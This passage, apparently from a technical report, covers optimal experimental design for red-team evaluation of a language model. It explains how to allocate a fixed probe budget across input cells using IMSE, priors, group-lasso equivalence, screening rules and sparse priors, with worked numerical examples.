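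The next step is to keep only the r patterns with the largest eigenvalues. The variation in the discarded patterns doesn't disappear, so the method treats it as extra noise. In a simulation that always returns the same output for the same input, this is the only noise. For probes, the evaluator would add it to the outcome variance. Finally, the method ignores correlations between these leftover errors at different points. The remaining problem has r unknown coefficients instead of thousands of unknown rates, and its approximate IMSE is

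trace[(Λ⁻¹ + Σ n_c φ(c)φ(c)ᵀ/σ̃_c²)⁻¹]

where Λ is the diagonal matrix of the retained eigenvalues, φ(c) lists the values of the r patterns in cell c, and σ̃_c² is the noise variance including the leftover part. This has the same form as the original problem, so the same relaxation, algorithm and optimality check apply. Each inversion now involves only an r × r matrix. The eigenvectors of the full matrix are still necessary, though only once, and Sagnol and Pronzato call this an important limitation. Kernels with a product structure or a sparse approximation can reduce the work.

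### What truncation costs

The two-cell example shows the effect of both approximations. Suppose the evaluator keeps only the first pattern, which accounts for 90% of the prior variance. This pattern has the same value in both cells, so every division of the 100 probes appears to leave a variance of 0.000157 in the retained pattern, or 0.000237 in total after adding back the discarded 0.00008. The true total ranges from 0.000214 for an even split, the best design, to 0.000275 with all probes in one cell, the worst. Truncation hides this range because the discarded pattern is the difference between the cells.

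The neglected correlations account for part of the error. All probes in the same cell share a leftover deviation, so averaging more of them doesn't remove it, but the approximation treats it as independent noise in each probe. For the even split, the approximate variance of the retained pattern is almost exactly right. With all probes in one cell, the true variance is 0.000202 and the approximation is 22% too low. The approximation therefore favours repeated probing of one cell more than it should.

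How many patterns to keep depends on the budget. Le Gratiet and Garnier (2012), in *Regularity dependence of the rate of convergence of the learning curve*, study a fixed budget of noisy observations, including repeats at the same point, which is closer to red teaming than a noise-free simulation is. They assume that the observation points are drawn at random according to the importance weights, scaled to add up to one, and that the noise is equal everywhere. As the number of points grows, IMSE approaches

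Σ τλ_k/(τ + λ_k)

where τ is the outcome variance divided by the total budget. A pattern with λ_k much larger than τ contributes about τ, so the probes have reduced its uncertainty to the level of the noise. A pattern with λ_k much smaller than τ contributes about λ_k, which means that the probes have taught the evaluator almost nothing about it. A sensible truncation therefore keeps at least the patterns with eigenvalues above τ. With importance weights of one half in the two-cell example, the eigenvalues are 0.00036 and 0.00004 and τ is 0.0001. The formula gives 0.000107, the exact average error of the even split. By this rule, the second pattern falls below the threshold, and yet dropping it made the designs indistinguishable, so it is wise to keep some patterns below τ as well.

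The same formula gives the rate at which the mean squared error falls as the budget grows. If only finitely many eigenvalues are non-zero, the error eventually falls in proportion to 1/N. For a field as rough as Brownian motion, it falls only in proportion to 1/√N, because each increase in the budget makes it possible to estimate finer patterns. An evaluator who divides inputs into very many cells with irregular rates may face the slower rate at every feasible budget. Le Gratiet and Garnier used their result to predict the budget needed for a given precision in a nuclear safety calculation, and found the prediction very accurate.

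### Numerical results

Gauthier and Pronzato report that their method easily produced designs with high IMSE efficiency in a series of examples. A companion paper, *Spectral approximation of the IMSE criterion for optimal designs*, bounds the truncation error and finds that a small number of patterns, relative to the number of candidate points, is often enough.

Sagnol and Pronzato report that, on a square grid of 1,089 points with ten patterns, the optimal design put almost all its weight on 12 well-spread points, each with between 6.9% and 9.6% of the total. Eight other points had a combined weight below 0.01%. In a second test, with 8,192 candidate points in five dimensions and 50 patterns, the multiplicative algorithm took 18,738 updates to meet a very strict tolerance and left positive weight on 217 points. Removing points that provably could not belong to an optimal design made the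 calculation about five times faster.

These tests measure how well the method solves the mathematical problem when the covariance is known. They are good evidence that the computation is feasible for several thousand cells, but because they used smooth fields and exact observations, they provide no evidence about how accurately the method would estimate a language model's failure rates.

### Rounding back to whole probes

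Multiplying the optimal shares by N rarely gives whole numbers. Suppose we add a third cell to the two-cell example, with the same prior and outcome variances but no correlation with the others. The optimal allocation of 100 probes is then 31.6, 31.6 and 36.8. The third cell gets more because only its own probes provide information about it. Rounding each number to the nearest integer gives 32, 32 and 37, which add up to 101.

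Pronzato recommends *Adams apportionment*, which maximises the smallest ratio of actual to ideal probes. The evaluator first gives one probe to each cell with a positive share, then gives each further probe to the cell whose count is smallest relative to its share. Here this gives 32, 31 and 37 probes, and the counts for the two correlated cells can be swapped. The total variance is less than 0.01% above the relaxed optimum. An equal split would be only 0.2% above it, because the variance changes very little near the optimum.

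Rounding is harder when the budget is small relative to the number of cells in the design. A hundred probes cannot cover 217 points, so Adams apportionment cannot be applied. Optimal designs also tend to contain clusters of neighbouring points with small weights. Pronzato merges these clusters, removes some of the remaining points and transfers their weight to others, then starts a direct search from the result, using the original IMSE. Gauthier and Pronzato use an exchange procedure, which repeatedly swaps a chosen point for a better one. Such searches can get stuck at a design that no single swap improves, even if a better design exists.

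Some rounding methods guarantee a minimum average efficiency. *On proportional volume sampling for experimental design in general spaces* (2020) analyses a method that draws a whole-number design at random using the relaxed optimum. With a prior, k probes and r unknown coefficients, its average efficiency is at least about 1 − r(r − 1)/2k when k is large. For four unknown rates and 2,000 probes, this is 99.7%. For 50 coefficients, the exact version of the bound guarantees only 54%. These are worst-case guarantees, and comparing the rounded design with the relaxed lower bound will usually show that the design is much better.

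### What the formula requires

Like the criteria for independent cells, the IMSE criterion does not require normally distributed rates or outcomes. A linear estimate is a weighted sum of the observed shares plus a constant. Its expected squared error, which Le Gratiet and Garnier expand before minimising, depends only on means, variances and covariances. Two priors with the same means and covariances therefore give the same best linear estimate, the same IMSE and the same optimal design, even if their shapes differ. *Optimal Design for Prediction in Random Field Models via Covariance Kernel Expansions* similarly notes that the spectral method applies to any random field with a known mean and covariance. Statisticians call working with only means and covariances the *Bayes linear* approach. *Sequential Bayesian optimal experimental design for structural reliability analysis* (2020) describes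 it as computationally equivalent to the full Bayesian calculation when the model is a Gaussian process, in which the unknown values at any set of inputs are jointly normal.

Yes/no outcomes also fit the formula exactly if the probes are independent given the rates. Their variance p_c(1 − p_c) depends on the unknown rate, but the expected squared error depends only on the average of this variance over the prior. If the prior mean is m_c, the evaluator can use that average, m_c(1 − m_c) − S_cc, as σ_c².

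With normality, the best linear estimate is also the best estimate of any kind. Without it, a non-linear estimate might have a smaller expected error. Normality also means that the posterior variance depends only on the prior, the noise and the number of probes in each cell, not on the outcomes, so the evaluator can compute it before running any probes. Early results therefore don't change where the later probes should go, and the evaluator can fix the whole design in advance.

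For example, suppose the prior for one cell is a beta distribution, a standard choice for unknown probabilities, with a mean of 1% and a standard deviation of 2%. After 100 probes, the linear formula gives a standard error of 0.9 percentage points, but the posterior standard deviation is 0.4 points if no probe fails and 1.8 points if five do. The formula is correct on average, since its variance is exactly the mean of the posterior variances over all possible outcomes. But an evaluator who saw five failures would have good reason to send more probes to that cell, which a design fixed in advance does not allow.

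With or without normality, the covariances have to be right. If the evaluator assumes a correlation of 0.8 in the two-cell example but the rates are uncorrelated, the even split is still optimal, but each cell's estimate relies too much on the other cell's results. The true total error of the estimates is then 0.00036, while the formula still gives 0.000214. The calculation would not reveal the mistake, because the formula takes the covariance matrix as given, without checking it against the results.

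The evaluator could estimate the covariances from the probes, but this calls for a different design. Pronzato gives an example with four observations on a five-by-five grid, in which the best points for predicting a field with a known covariance differ from the best points for estimating the covariance. Spread-out points are better for prediction, while points close together are better for estimating the covariance because they show how quickly the values change with distance. Estimating the covariance also adds a term to the prediction error, though Pronzato notes that this term quickly vanishes as the number of observations grows.

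## Why the optimal design leaves many cells unprobed

Designs that minimise IMSE often put no probes in most cells, as in Sagnol and Pronzato's grid test. This results from the evaluator's prior and the size of the budget, and a design can leave cells unprobed even if no cell's failure rate is close to zero.

### The zero-allocation rule

Suppose that the cells are independent and that the evaluator has a prior variance S_cc for the failure rate of each cell c. After n_c probes, the posterior variance is

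1/(1/S_cc + n_c/σ_c²) = σ_c²/(n_c + b_c), where b_c = σ_c²/S_cc

The prior therefore has the same effect as b_c extra probes. The evaluator wants to minimise

IMSE = Σ v_cσ_c²/(n_c + b_c)

Without a prior, every cell with some importance and some noise gets probes, because the variance of an unprobed cell would be infinite. With a prior, that variance is only S_cc, so it can be best to leave the cell alone. In cells that do get probes, the Lagrange condition makes the value of one more probe, v_cσ_c²/(n_c + b_c)², equal to the same constant λ. Solving for n_c gives √v_c × σ_c/√λ − b_c. If this is negative, the best feasible number is zero, so the rule is

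n_c = max(0, a_c − b_c), where a_c = √v_c × σ_c/√λ

The evaluator lowers λ until the n_c add up to N. A cell gets no probes if a_c is no larger than b_c, because even its first probe would be worth no more than another probe elsewhere. This happens when the cell has little importance or when its prior variance is small compared with the noise. As the noise rises, a_c grows with σ_c and b_c with σ_c². At a given λ, the cell therefore gets more probes at first, then fewer, and eventually none, when its results are too uninformative to be worth collecting.

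Kleywegt, Milz and colleagues derive a similar rule in *Optimal Spectral Design with Prior Information* (2026) for experiments that can measure any direction in a space, where earlier data give some information about each direction. They describe the solution as pouring water into buckets. In their example, five buckets start at levels 1.0, 1.1, 1.1, 1.3 and 3.0, and the experimenter pours in two units. The final levels are 1.1, 1.3, 2.05, 2.05 and 3.0. The fifth bucket gets nothing because it starts above the final water level. The first two stop early because two measurements cannot improve all the directions at once. For cells with equal importance and noise, b_c is the starting level and a_c is the common water level.

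### The four cells with a prior

In the four-cell example, suppose the evaluator's best guess for each cell is its true failure rate, and each prior standard deviation equals the guess. Cell A's prior then has a mean and standard deviation of 0.0001. For a rare failure with rate p, the outcome variance is about p and the prior variance is p², so b_c is about 1/p. The prior therefore carries about as much information as the number of probes needed, on average, to produce one failure.

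The table gives the design for 2,000 probes, with traffic shares as importance weights.

| Cell | b_c | a_c | Probes | Budget needed before the cell gets any |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 9,999 | 639 | 0 | about 41,000 |
| B | 999 | 602 | 0 | about 3,400 |
| C | 99 | 899 | 800 | about 130 |
| D | 4 | 1,204 | 1,200 | none |

Cells A and B carry 98% of the traffic and 23% of the failures, but they get no probes. This allocation uses the outcome variances p_c(1 − p_c) from the earlier designs. Averaging the variances over the prior would move about 70 probes from D to C and still leave A and B unprobed. If the evaluator wants only the overall failure rate, the weights become the squared traffic shares, and B gets 533 probes, C 986 and D 481. A still gets none, although Neyman allocation, which uses no prior, gave it 1,275.

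If the prior is right, this is a good use of the budget. Even spending all 2,000 probes on A would reduce the standard deviation of its rate by only 9%.

If the prior is wrong, the error could be large. Suppose A's true rate is 0.001 instead of 0.0001. A would then contribute 0.0009 to the overall failure rate, more than the evaluator's estimate of 0.00075 for all cells combined. The true overall rate would be 0.00156, and the probes could not reveal the mistake because none goes to A. The formula would give a standard error of 0.00014, so the true rate would be about six standard errors above the estimate. Neyman allocation, which probes A, has a standard error more than twice as large. The apparent gain in precision comes mostly from the prior, which the formula treats as equivalent to 10,000 probes in A.

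So the design is only as reliable as the evidence behind the prior for the quiet cells. If the evaluator's guess for A comes from 10,000 logged conversations with one failure, b_A reflects real data. But a standard deviation of 0.0001 is hard to defend when the guess comes from a feeling that everyday questions are harmless.

### The link to the group lasso

When cells are correlated, the optimal design has no formula as simple as max(0, a_c − b_c), but it is often sparse too. Sagnol and Pauwels explain this by proving that the design problem is equivalent to a regression with a *group lasso* penalty. The ordinary *lasso* penalises the absolute size of the coefficients, which sets many of them exactly to zero. The group lasso does this to whole groups of coefficients at once.

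The proof starts from the estimates instead of the allocation. Each estimated failure rate is a weighted sum of the cells' results and the prior guesses. Let X be the matrix of weights on the results, with each row scaled by the square root of that cell's importance. Column x_c then contains the weights that cell c's result gets in all the estimates, and its length ‖x_c‖ is zero if no estimate uses that result. The total error has a part due to the prior guesses and a part due to noise:

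‖(X − L^½)S^½‖² + Σ σ_c²‖x_c‖²/n_c

For a fixed allocation, minimising this over X gives the IMSE. Sagnol and Pauwels instead fix X and minimise over the allocation. The first part doesn't involve n_c, and the second is smallest when n_c is proportional to σ_c‖x_c‖, by the same result that gave Neyman allocation. Substituting this back leaves a problem with no allocation in it:

minimise ‖(X − L^½)S^½‖² + (1/N)(Σ σ_c‖x_c‖)²

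The first term is an ordinary least-squares error, and the second is the square of a group-lasso penalty. The minimum equals the lowest possible IMSE, and the optimal share of cell c is σ_c‖x_c‖ divided by the sum of these products over all cells. The paper assumes equal noise everywhere, but dividing each cell's results by σ_c reduces the general case to this one. An earlier paper used the group lasso to choose measurement points, but only as a heuristic, whereas squaring the penalty makes the equivalence exact.

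To see why the penalty leaves some cells unprobed, suppose the cells are independent. The estimate for cell c gives weight k to the cell's own result and 1 − k to the prior guess. Raising k slightly from zero reduces the first term by about 2v_cS_cc × k and raises the penalty by about 2√λ × √v_c × σ_c × k. Both changes are proportional to k, so if the increase is larger, the best k is exactly zero and the cell gets no probes. In cell B, the increase is 1.7 times the reduction. If the penalty were a sum of squares, its increase would be proportional to k², so a small enough k would always be worthwhile and every cell would get some probes.

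When cells are correlated, a cell can also go unprobed because probes of its neighbours provide enough information about it. In the earlier two-cell example, if the cells are independent, the second gets no probes once its importance falls below 4% of the first's. With a correlation of 0.8, that threshold rises to about 7%.

The equivalence also leads to algorithms that produce exact zeros. Sagnol and Pauwels's algorithm updates one column of X at a time and sets the whole column to zero if the cell's contribution falls below a threshold. One-at-a-time methods can get stuck when a penalty links all the cells, as this one does, but Sagnol and Pauwels prove that theirs reaches the minimum. The multiplicative algorithm shrinks shares toward zero without ever reaching it, so the evaluator has to decide which tiny shares to ignore.

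### Discarding cells during the calculation

Sagnol and Pronzato use the same equivalence to rule out cells before the calculation has found the optimal design. Their *screening rules* are safe, meaning they never discard a cell that belongs to the optimal design.

By the equivalence theorem, a cell gets no probes if g_c, the value of one more probe there, is below the maximum at the optimum. At an earlier stage, the values of g_c are only approximate, but s, the scaled gap in the multiplicative algorithm's stopping rule, limits how wrong they can be. An evaluator can discard cell c if

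√g_max − √g_c > √(s × (1/N + 1/b_c))

As the design improves, s shrinks and the test can discard more cells. In the four-cell example, the test starts from an equal split of 500 probes per cell and discards A immediately. It discards B after two updates of the square-root version of the multiplicative algorithm, so only C and D are left to optimise.

Screening is hardly necessary for four cells but becomes useful with thousands. In Sagnol and Pronzato's experiment with 8,192 candidate points, these rules produced the fivefold speed-up by leaving fewer points to process in each update, though they didn't reduce the number of updates. An older screening rule eliminated more points but took so long to run that the overall calculation was the slowest of all the methods compared.

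In another of Sagnol and Pronzato's examples, the aim was to choose which of 6,000 images of handwritten digits to label in order to predict the label of one new image, a six. The optimal design used ten images, all sixes. For problems with a single target, such as estimating an overall failure rate, they also give an algorithm that follows the exact design as the noise falls relative to the budget and records each point where a candidate enters or leaves. At one noise level, it found the exact design in 3 seconds, while updating one coefficient at a time took 29 seconds to find an approximate one. Extending the algorithm to IMSE is not straightforward.

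### When opening a cell has a fixed cost

The designs so far leave cells unprobed without any reward for using fewer cells. Engineers who place physical sensors often add such a reward, because each location either has a sensor or doesn't. *A-Optimal Design of Experiments for Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Linear Inverse Problems* (Alexanderian, Petra and colleagues, 2013) gives each candidate location a weight between 0 and 1 and minimises the total posterior variance plus γ times a penalty on the weights. An *ℓ1 penalty* is the sum of the weights. It sets many weights to zero but leaves others at fractions such as 0.4, which have no clear meaning for a sensor. An *ℓ0 penalty* counts the non-zero weights, which is the number engineers want to reduce, but it is hard to optimise because each weight's contribution jumps from 0 to 1 as soon as the weight is above zero. The paper replaces this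 jump with a smooth curve and makes the curve steeper in stages until every weight is 0 or 1.

They tested both penalties on the task of reconstructing the initial concentration of a substance carried by a flow, with 122 possible sensor sites around two model buildings. The smoothed ℓ0 designs consistently beat ℓ1 designs with the same number of sensors. An evenly spaced design had 7% more average variance than an optimised design of 20 sensors, and two random designs had 26% and 36% more.

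An ℓ1 penalty doesn't change the optimal design when the number of probes is fixed, because the shares always add up to one and so the penalty is the same for every design. If the number of probes isn't fixed, γ is the penalty per probe and replaces λ in the zero-allocation rule.

An ℓ0 penalty is useful if probing a cell at all has a fixed cost, such as hiring a specialist to judge medical answers or building a test environment for a coding agent. With 5,000 probes, the zero-allocation rule gives 359 to cell B. If B's fixed cost exceeded the price of about 150 probes, the evaluator would do better to leave B unprobed.

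The weight γ controls the number of locations only indirectly, so Alexanderian and colleagues may have to solve the problem several times to get the number they want. Aarset (2024), in *Global optimality conditions for sensor placement*, sets a hard limit on the number of sensors. He first allows fractional sensors and proves a test for the optimum based on how much each location would reduce the error. Locations where the reduction is above a cut-off get a full sensor, those below it get none, and only those exactly at the cut-off can have fractions. No all-or-nothing design can have a lower error than this one. His algorithm then keeps the full and empty locations fixed and pushes the remaining fractions toward 0 or 1. It is plausible that the best all-or-nothing design agrees with the fractional one at the fixed locations, but Aarset doesn't prove it.

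A red-team cell with a limited supply of fresh prompts corresponds to a full location. The evaluator uses all of that cell's prompts and divides the remaining probes among the other cells by the usual rule.

### Keeping some probes in quiet cells

An evaluator who doesn't fully trust the prior can set a minimum number of probes per cell, widen the prior for quiet cells or reserve part of the budget for random traffic. For the four-cell example, the table shows how much each option increases IMSE if the original prior is right. The last two columns give the chance of seeing at least one failure in A if its true rate is higher than the guess of 0.0001.

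| Design | A | B | C | D | Price | Chance if A's rate is 0.001 | Chance if A's rate is 0.01 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No safeguard | 0 | 0 | 800 | 1,200 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| At least 100 per cell | 100 | 100 | 714 | 1,086 | 7% | 10% | 63% |
| At least 300 per cell | 300 | 300 | 543 | 857 | 30% | 26% | 95% |
| Priors for A and B ten times as wide | 323 | 388 | 496 | 793 | 39% | 28% | 96% |
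| 200 probes from random traffic | 180 | 16 | 716 | 1,088 | 8% | 16% | 84% |

None of these safeguards is likely to detect a failure rate of 0.001 in A. Having a 95% chance of seeing a failure at that rate would take about 3,000 probes in A alone, more than the whole budget. The safeguards do protect against larger mistakes. If A's rate were 0.01, the overall failure rate would be more than 12 times the estimate, and a minimum of 300 probes in A would have about a 95% chance of producing a failure.

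A minimum is easy to add to the calculation. Sagnol and Pauwels note that the Bayesian formula also applies when an experimenter has already committed to a first batch of measurements and must choose a second. The evaluator can treat the minimum as the first batch, add its information to the prior and optimise the remaining queries as before.

When the minimum number of probes in a quiet cell turns up a failure, the evaluator should run more probes there and be willing to abandon the prior. If the guess for A is right, 300 probes have only a 3% chance of producing a failure. Yet if one occurs, the formula raises the estimate for A only from 0.0001 to 0.0002, because the prior still counts as 10,000 probes.

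A wider prior lets the estimate adjust to the data automatically, but the adjustment can be too large. With the wide priors in the table, one failure in A raises the estimated overall rate from 0.00075 to about 0.0028. The 39% penalty assumes that the evaluator uses the wide priors only to choose the design and the original ones for the estimates. Using the wide priors for both nearly doubles the IMSE if the original priors were right.

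The random reserve gives up about as much as a minimum of 100 but puts more probes in A, because A has most of the traffic. It also includes inputs that the evaluator assigned to the wrong cell or forgot to assign, and it provides a small sample whose failure rate doesn't depend on the prior. Mixing traffic into the sampling distribution in importance sampling is a related idea. However, the reserve puts very few probes in small cells. A quiet cell with 0.2% of the traffic would get 0.4 probes on average, compared with 100 under the minimum.

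The choice between the two may depend on the number of cells. With 100 cells, a minimum of 20 probes each would use the entire budget of 2,000, while a reserve of 200 takes up the same amount of the budget however many cells there are.

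## Designing for failure rates that are mostly zero and never negative

The zero-allocation rule assigns no queries to some cells, whatever the failure rates are. An evaluator may also believe that the rates are sparse, meaning that most cells never or almost never fail and a few fail often, without anyone knowing beforehand which ones. A normal prior cannot express this belief. It is symmetric around the prior guess, so for a cell with a guess of 0.5% and a standard deviation of 2 percentage points, it assigns a 40% probability to a negative failure rate.

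### Ruling out negative rates

A *truncated normal* prior keeps the part of the bell curve above zero and scales it up so that its total probability is 1. In the example, this raises the mean from 0.5% to 1.8% and lowers the standard deviation to 1.3 points, so an evaluator who expects a failure rate of 0.5% has to start from different parameters.

The most probable rates under this prior solve the same least-squares problem as before, with the added condition that no rate is negative. If the cells are independent, the condition replaces negative estimates with zero. If they are correlated, it changes other estimates too. Suppose two cells have prior guesses of 2% and 0.5%, standard deviations of 2 points before truncation and a correlation of 0.8. The evaluator runs 200 probes in the first cell and finds no failures, and runs none in the second. The unconstrained formula estimates 0.4% for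 the first cell and −0.8% for the second. With the condition, the second estimate is zero and the first rises to 0.6%, because a negative estimate for the second cell no longer pulls it down.

A truncated normal still doesn't describe a deployment in which most cells are clean. With a guess of 0.5% and a standard deviation of 2 percentage points, it gives only a 3% chance that a cell's failure rate is below 0.1%.

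### A spike at zero

A *spike-and-slab* prior combines a probability that the failure rate is exactly zero (the spike) with a distribution over positive rates (the slab). In the simplest version, the slab is a single value. For example, a cell might have a 5% chance of having a failure rate of 0.1 and a 95% chance of never failing.

Twenty probes all come back clean with probability 0.9²⁰, or 12%, if the cell has a 10% failure rate, and with certainty if its rate is zero. By Bayes' rule, 20 clean probes reduce the probability that the cell is a failing one from 5% to 0.05 × 0.12/(0.05 × 0.12 + 0.95), which is 0.64%. A single failure raises it to 100%, because a cell with a rate of zero cannot fail.

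Write r for the failing rate, π for the prior probability of a failing cell and q_n for that probability after n clean probes. The variance is zero after any failure and r²q_n(1 − q_n) after a clean run. Averaged over the possible results, it is

r²(1 − π)q_n

The table compares this with the linear formula, using the same prior mean and variance.

| Probes | Chance of a failing cell if all are clean | Expected variance, full calculation | Expected variance, linear formula |
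| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 5% | 0.000475 | 0.000475 |
| 1 | 4.5% | 0.000430 | 0.000430 |
| 5 | 3.0% | 0.000286 | 0.000311 |
| 20 | 0.64% | 0.00006 | 0.00015 |
| 40 | 0.08% | 0.000007 | 0.00009 |

The variance eventually falls exponentially with the number of probes, n, under the full calculation, but only in proportion to 1/n under the linear formula. The linear formula does worse because its estimate has to be a weighted average of the prior guess and the observed share of failures. After one failure in 20 probes, it estimates a rate of 3.6%, although under this prior any failure means the rate is 10%.

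A design that uses only means and covariances cannot take advantage of sparsity. In *Compressive Measurement Designs for Estimating Structured Signals in Structured Clutter*, Jain, Soni and Haupt (2013) use a mixture prior whose components each allow only certain entries to be non-zero. To keep the problem tractable, they consider only linear estimates, so the prior's components affect the design only through their average covariance. If every set of ten cells is equally likely to be the failing set, this average is the same for every cell, and the design is the same as it would be if every cell's rate varied a little.

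In the full calculation, the expected variance is convex in n only when a cell is more likely to be clean than to fail. For a cell that probably fails, the second clean probe can reduce the expected variance more than the first, so the equivalence theorem no longer guarantees that a design is the best one just because no single shift improves it.

### Why results should now steer the probes

In practice, the evaluator doesn't know the rate at which a bad cell fails. Suppose the spike still has a probability of 95%, and the slab is a beta distribution with a mean of 10%, under which low rates are more likely than high ones. Before any probes, the standard deviation of the cell's rate is 3.0 percentage points. It falls to 0.6 points after 20 clean probes, but rises to 4.5 points after 20 probes with one failure, because the evaluator now knows that the cell fails but not how often. The linear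 formula gives 1.3 points in both cases.

The main argument for spending the budget in stages is that early results change where the next probe should go. One more probe reduces the expected variance about 30 times as much in the cell with one failure as in the cell with none.

The average precision of a fixed design improves much less. Over all possible results of 20 probes, the full calculation gives an expected variance of 0.000153 and the linear formula gives 0.000166, a difference of 8%. Most of the large advantage in the table came from assuming that every failing cell fails at exactly 10%.

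Judge errors also weaken the inference from a single failure. In the earlier example, a cell fails at a rate of either 10% or zero. If the judge wrongly flags 1% of good responses, one flag in 20 probes raises the probability that the cell fails at 10% only from 5% to 7%. With such a judge, the evaluator should recheck a flagged response before sending hundreds of probes to its cell.

### Choosing the design for a constrained estimate

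When an estimate must respect limits such as non-negativity, its expected error usually has no simple formula. Ruthotto, Chung and Chung (2017), in *Optimal Experimental Design for Constrained Inverse Problems*, handle this with *bilevel optimisation*, in which one optimisation problem contains another. They use a truncated normal prior. The inner problem finds the most probable unknowns for a given design, subject to the limits. The outer problem chooses non-negative design weights that minimise the average squared error of these estimates plus an ℓ1 penalty on the weights.

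The test problem is to choose the angles for tomography, which reconstructs the inside of an object from X-ray projections at different angles. For each of 20 training images, the method simulates noisy projections, reconstructs the image and compares the result with the original. It then adjusts the angles' weights to reduce the average error and the penalty. A second run without the penalty refines the weights of the angles that remain.

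One set of images contained rectangles with horizontal and vertical edges, for which the ideal angles are 0 and 90 degrees. The method chose these two angles when the reconstruction ruled out negative brightness. For pentagons, the ideal angles are 27, 63, 99, 135 and 171 degrees, and the method chose 25, 64, 99, 136 and 171. Overall, reconstructions with a lower limit of zero, or with both lower and upper limits, needed fewer projections and had smaller errors than unconstrained ones. The benefit was greatest for images with only black and white pixels. In a separate test with only two angles, adding the limits also changed the best pair for pentagons.

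These results show that non-negativity can change the best design. Each projection adds up the brightness along many lines through the object. If a line's total is zero and no pixel can be negative, every pixel on that line must be zero. But we can't make this kind of inference about other cells from a probe of a single cell unless the prior links them. The reported errors are also for the training images, so they don't show how well the designs work on new ones.

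Marques and Rey (2026), in *Sparse Experimental Design for Nonsmooth Estimators via Bilevel Optimization*, extend the approach to estimators such as the lasso. They argue that the classical criteria score a statistical model, while the actual error depends on the estimator, including how much it shrinks its estimates and which ones it sets to zero. Their method instead scores each design by how well the resulting estimates predict held-out measurements. It also adds a penalty for each measurement that rises steeply near a weight of zero and flattens out near one, which removes low-weight measurements without reducing high-weight ones much. A discarded measurement stays out unless its benefit to the estimate exceeds its penalty. Raising the penalty in steps produces progressively smaller designs in a single run.

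In a simulation with 240 possible measurements and 80 unknowns, eight of them non-zero, designs with at most 40 measurements had a median error 43% lower than A-optimal designs of the same size and 51% lower than random ones. The advantage shrank as the number of measurements grew.

Both methods learn from examples. For red teaming, the natural examples would be maps of failure rates from earlier models, but these may be a poor guide, because Williams and colleagues found that prompts from past failures predicted the direction of change no better than chance.

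### Estimates of zero that still carry uncertainty

After a run with no failures, the most probable failure rate is often exactly zero, but it would be a mistake to choose further probes as if that estimate were certain. *Large Scale Variational Inference and Experimental Design for Sparse Generalized Linear Models* (Seeger and Nickisch, 2008) describes an earlier design method that did this. After a few measurements, the method set most unknowns to zero with no remaining variance. Measuring those unknowns again then appeared worthless, so the method stayed confined to the few it had not set to zero, and it failed badly on real images.

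Seeger and Nickisch use a Laplace prior, which has a sharp peak at zero and heavier tails than a normal distribution. They approximate the posterior with a normal distribution that leaves some variance in every unknown. At each step, they take the measurement with the largest expected information gain and refit the approximation. For log-concave priors such as the Laplace, each refit is a convex problem with a single solution, which matters when a program chooses many measurements in a row without supervision.

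They applied this to magnetic resonance scans of the brain, where scan time is proportional to the number of columns of data measured. Every design began with the same 32 central columns and added more from the remaining 224. The optimised designs gave substantially smaller errors than designs that spaced the added columns evenly, added them outward from the centre or chose them at random, especially with few columns. The published comparison chose and tested the columns on the same data, though Seeger and Nickisch report comparable gains on other subjects in a larger study.

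They also found that a stronger preference for zeros can make the estimates worse. The most extreme prior they tried smoothed away fine detail and left a "caricature" of the image. A spike that is too large would do similar damage in red teaming. If the spike in the first example had probability 99.9% instead of 95%, an undetected failing cell would look unimportant from the start.

### Why compressed sensing does not carry over

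*Compressed sensing* methods recover a sparse list of numbers from far fewer measurements than the list has entries. If only k of n entries are non-zero, they need on the order of k × log(n/k) measurements. For ten non-zero entries among 10,000, this is about 70, multiplied by a constant. A red team might hope to find ten failing cells among 10,000 with a similar number of probes.

Each measurement in compressed sensing is a weighted sum of many entries, usually with random weights, whereas a red-team query tests only one input. Jain and colleagues call the ability to measure such sums essential to compressed sensing. When no entry can be negative, a sum of 5,000 entries that comes back as zero can show that all of them are zero.

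When failures are isolated, finding them all takes a nearly exhaustive search. Suppose that 10,000 cells have equal traffic, that ten of them fail every time, and that every set of ten is equally likely. An evaluator with 2,000 probes can do no better than test 2,000 different cells, which finds two of the ten on average. Adapting to the results doesn't help, because neither a clean response nor a failure indicates which untested cell to try next. If the bad cells fail only 10% of the time, the evaluator needs 29 probes per cell to have a 95% chance of catching each bad one, or 290,000 probes in total.

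Drawing probes at random from a group of cells doesn't get around this, because each response still depends on only one input. Putting ten questions into a single prompt would mix them, but the longer prompt is a new input that may have a different failure rate.

Isolated failures are less of an obstacle to estimating the overall failure rate. In the example where ten cells always fail, the overall rate is 0.1%, and 2,000 probes in randomly chosen cells estimate it with a standard error of about 0.06 percentage points. The estimate is rough but unbiased, even though the evaluator cannot identify most of the failing cells.

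### When failures share features

The search becomes much easier if a few features of the input explain the failures. Suppose the evaluator records 1,000 features of each cell, such as the language or whether the conversation contains a web page. If each feature adds a fixed amount to the failure rate, and that amount is zero for most features, the sparse unknowns are the features' effects. Probing an input that has 20 of the features measures the sum of their effects, so even a probe of one input is a mixed measurement.

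Suppose one feature appears in 100 of 10,000 cells and raises their failure rate from zero to 20%. The evaluator probes 2,000 random cells once each. On average, 20 probes land in cells with the feature and four of them fail. If each of the other 999 features appears independently in 1% of cells, the chance that all four failures also share one of those features is about 1 in 100,000. The evaluator can then predict failures in the 80 or so affected cells that no probe visited. If the 100 failing cells had nothing in common, the four failures would not help the evaluator predict which other cells fail.

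An experiment by Marques and Rey shows how this can work with separate readings. They chose which pixels to read, one per measurement, in 196-pixel pictures of clothing. A few wave-like patterns describe most of each picture, so one pixel carried information about the others. With at most 32 pixels, the median error was 36% lower than with randomly chosen pixels, but above 64 pixels the method did no better than random selection. With very few readings, the estimator sometimes returned a completely blank picture, as it did for 3 of 512 test images at 16 pixels. The corresponding mistake in red teaming would be a map with no failures anywhere.

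Eftekhari and colleagues study design for such a sparse linear model when there are fewer observations than features. They use a *debiased lasso*, which estimates the effects with a lasso and then corrects for the resulting shrinkage. Some bias remains after the correction, and they give an example in which it is arbitrarily large because the design only minimises variance. They therefore require the design to keep enough variation in every direction of the feature space. An evaluator would then need to keep probing combinations of features that seem irrelevant to the target.

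Their theory also requires a fairly large sample. Take the logarithm of the total number of features, raise it to the power 1.5, and multiply by the number of features that matter. The result has to be small compared with the square root of the number of observations. With three relevant features out of 1,000, it is about 54, while the square root of 2,000 is about 45. Because the condition is for very large samples, this comparison doesn't prove that 2,000 probes are too few, but the theory doesn't guarantee that they are enough. The theory also assumes that the noise doesn't depend on the input, whereas the variance of a yes/no outcome changes with the failure rate.

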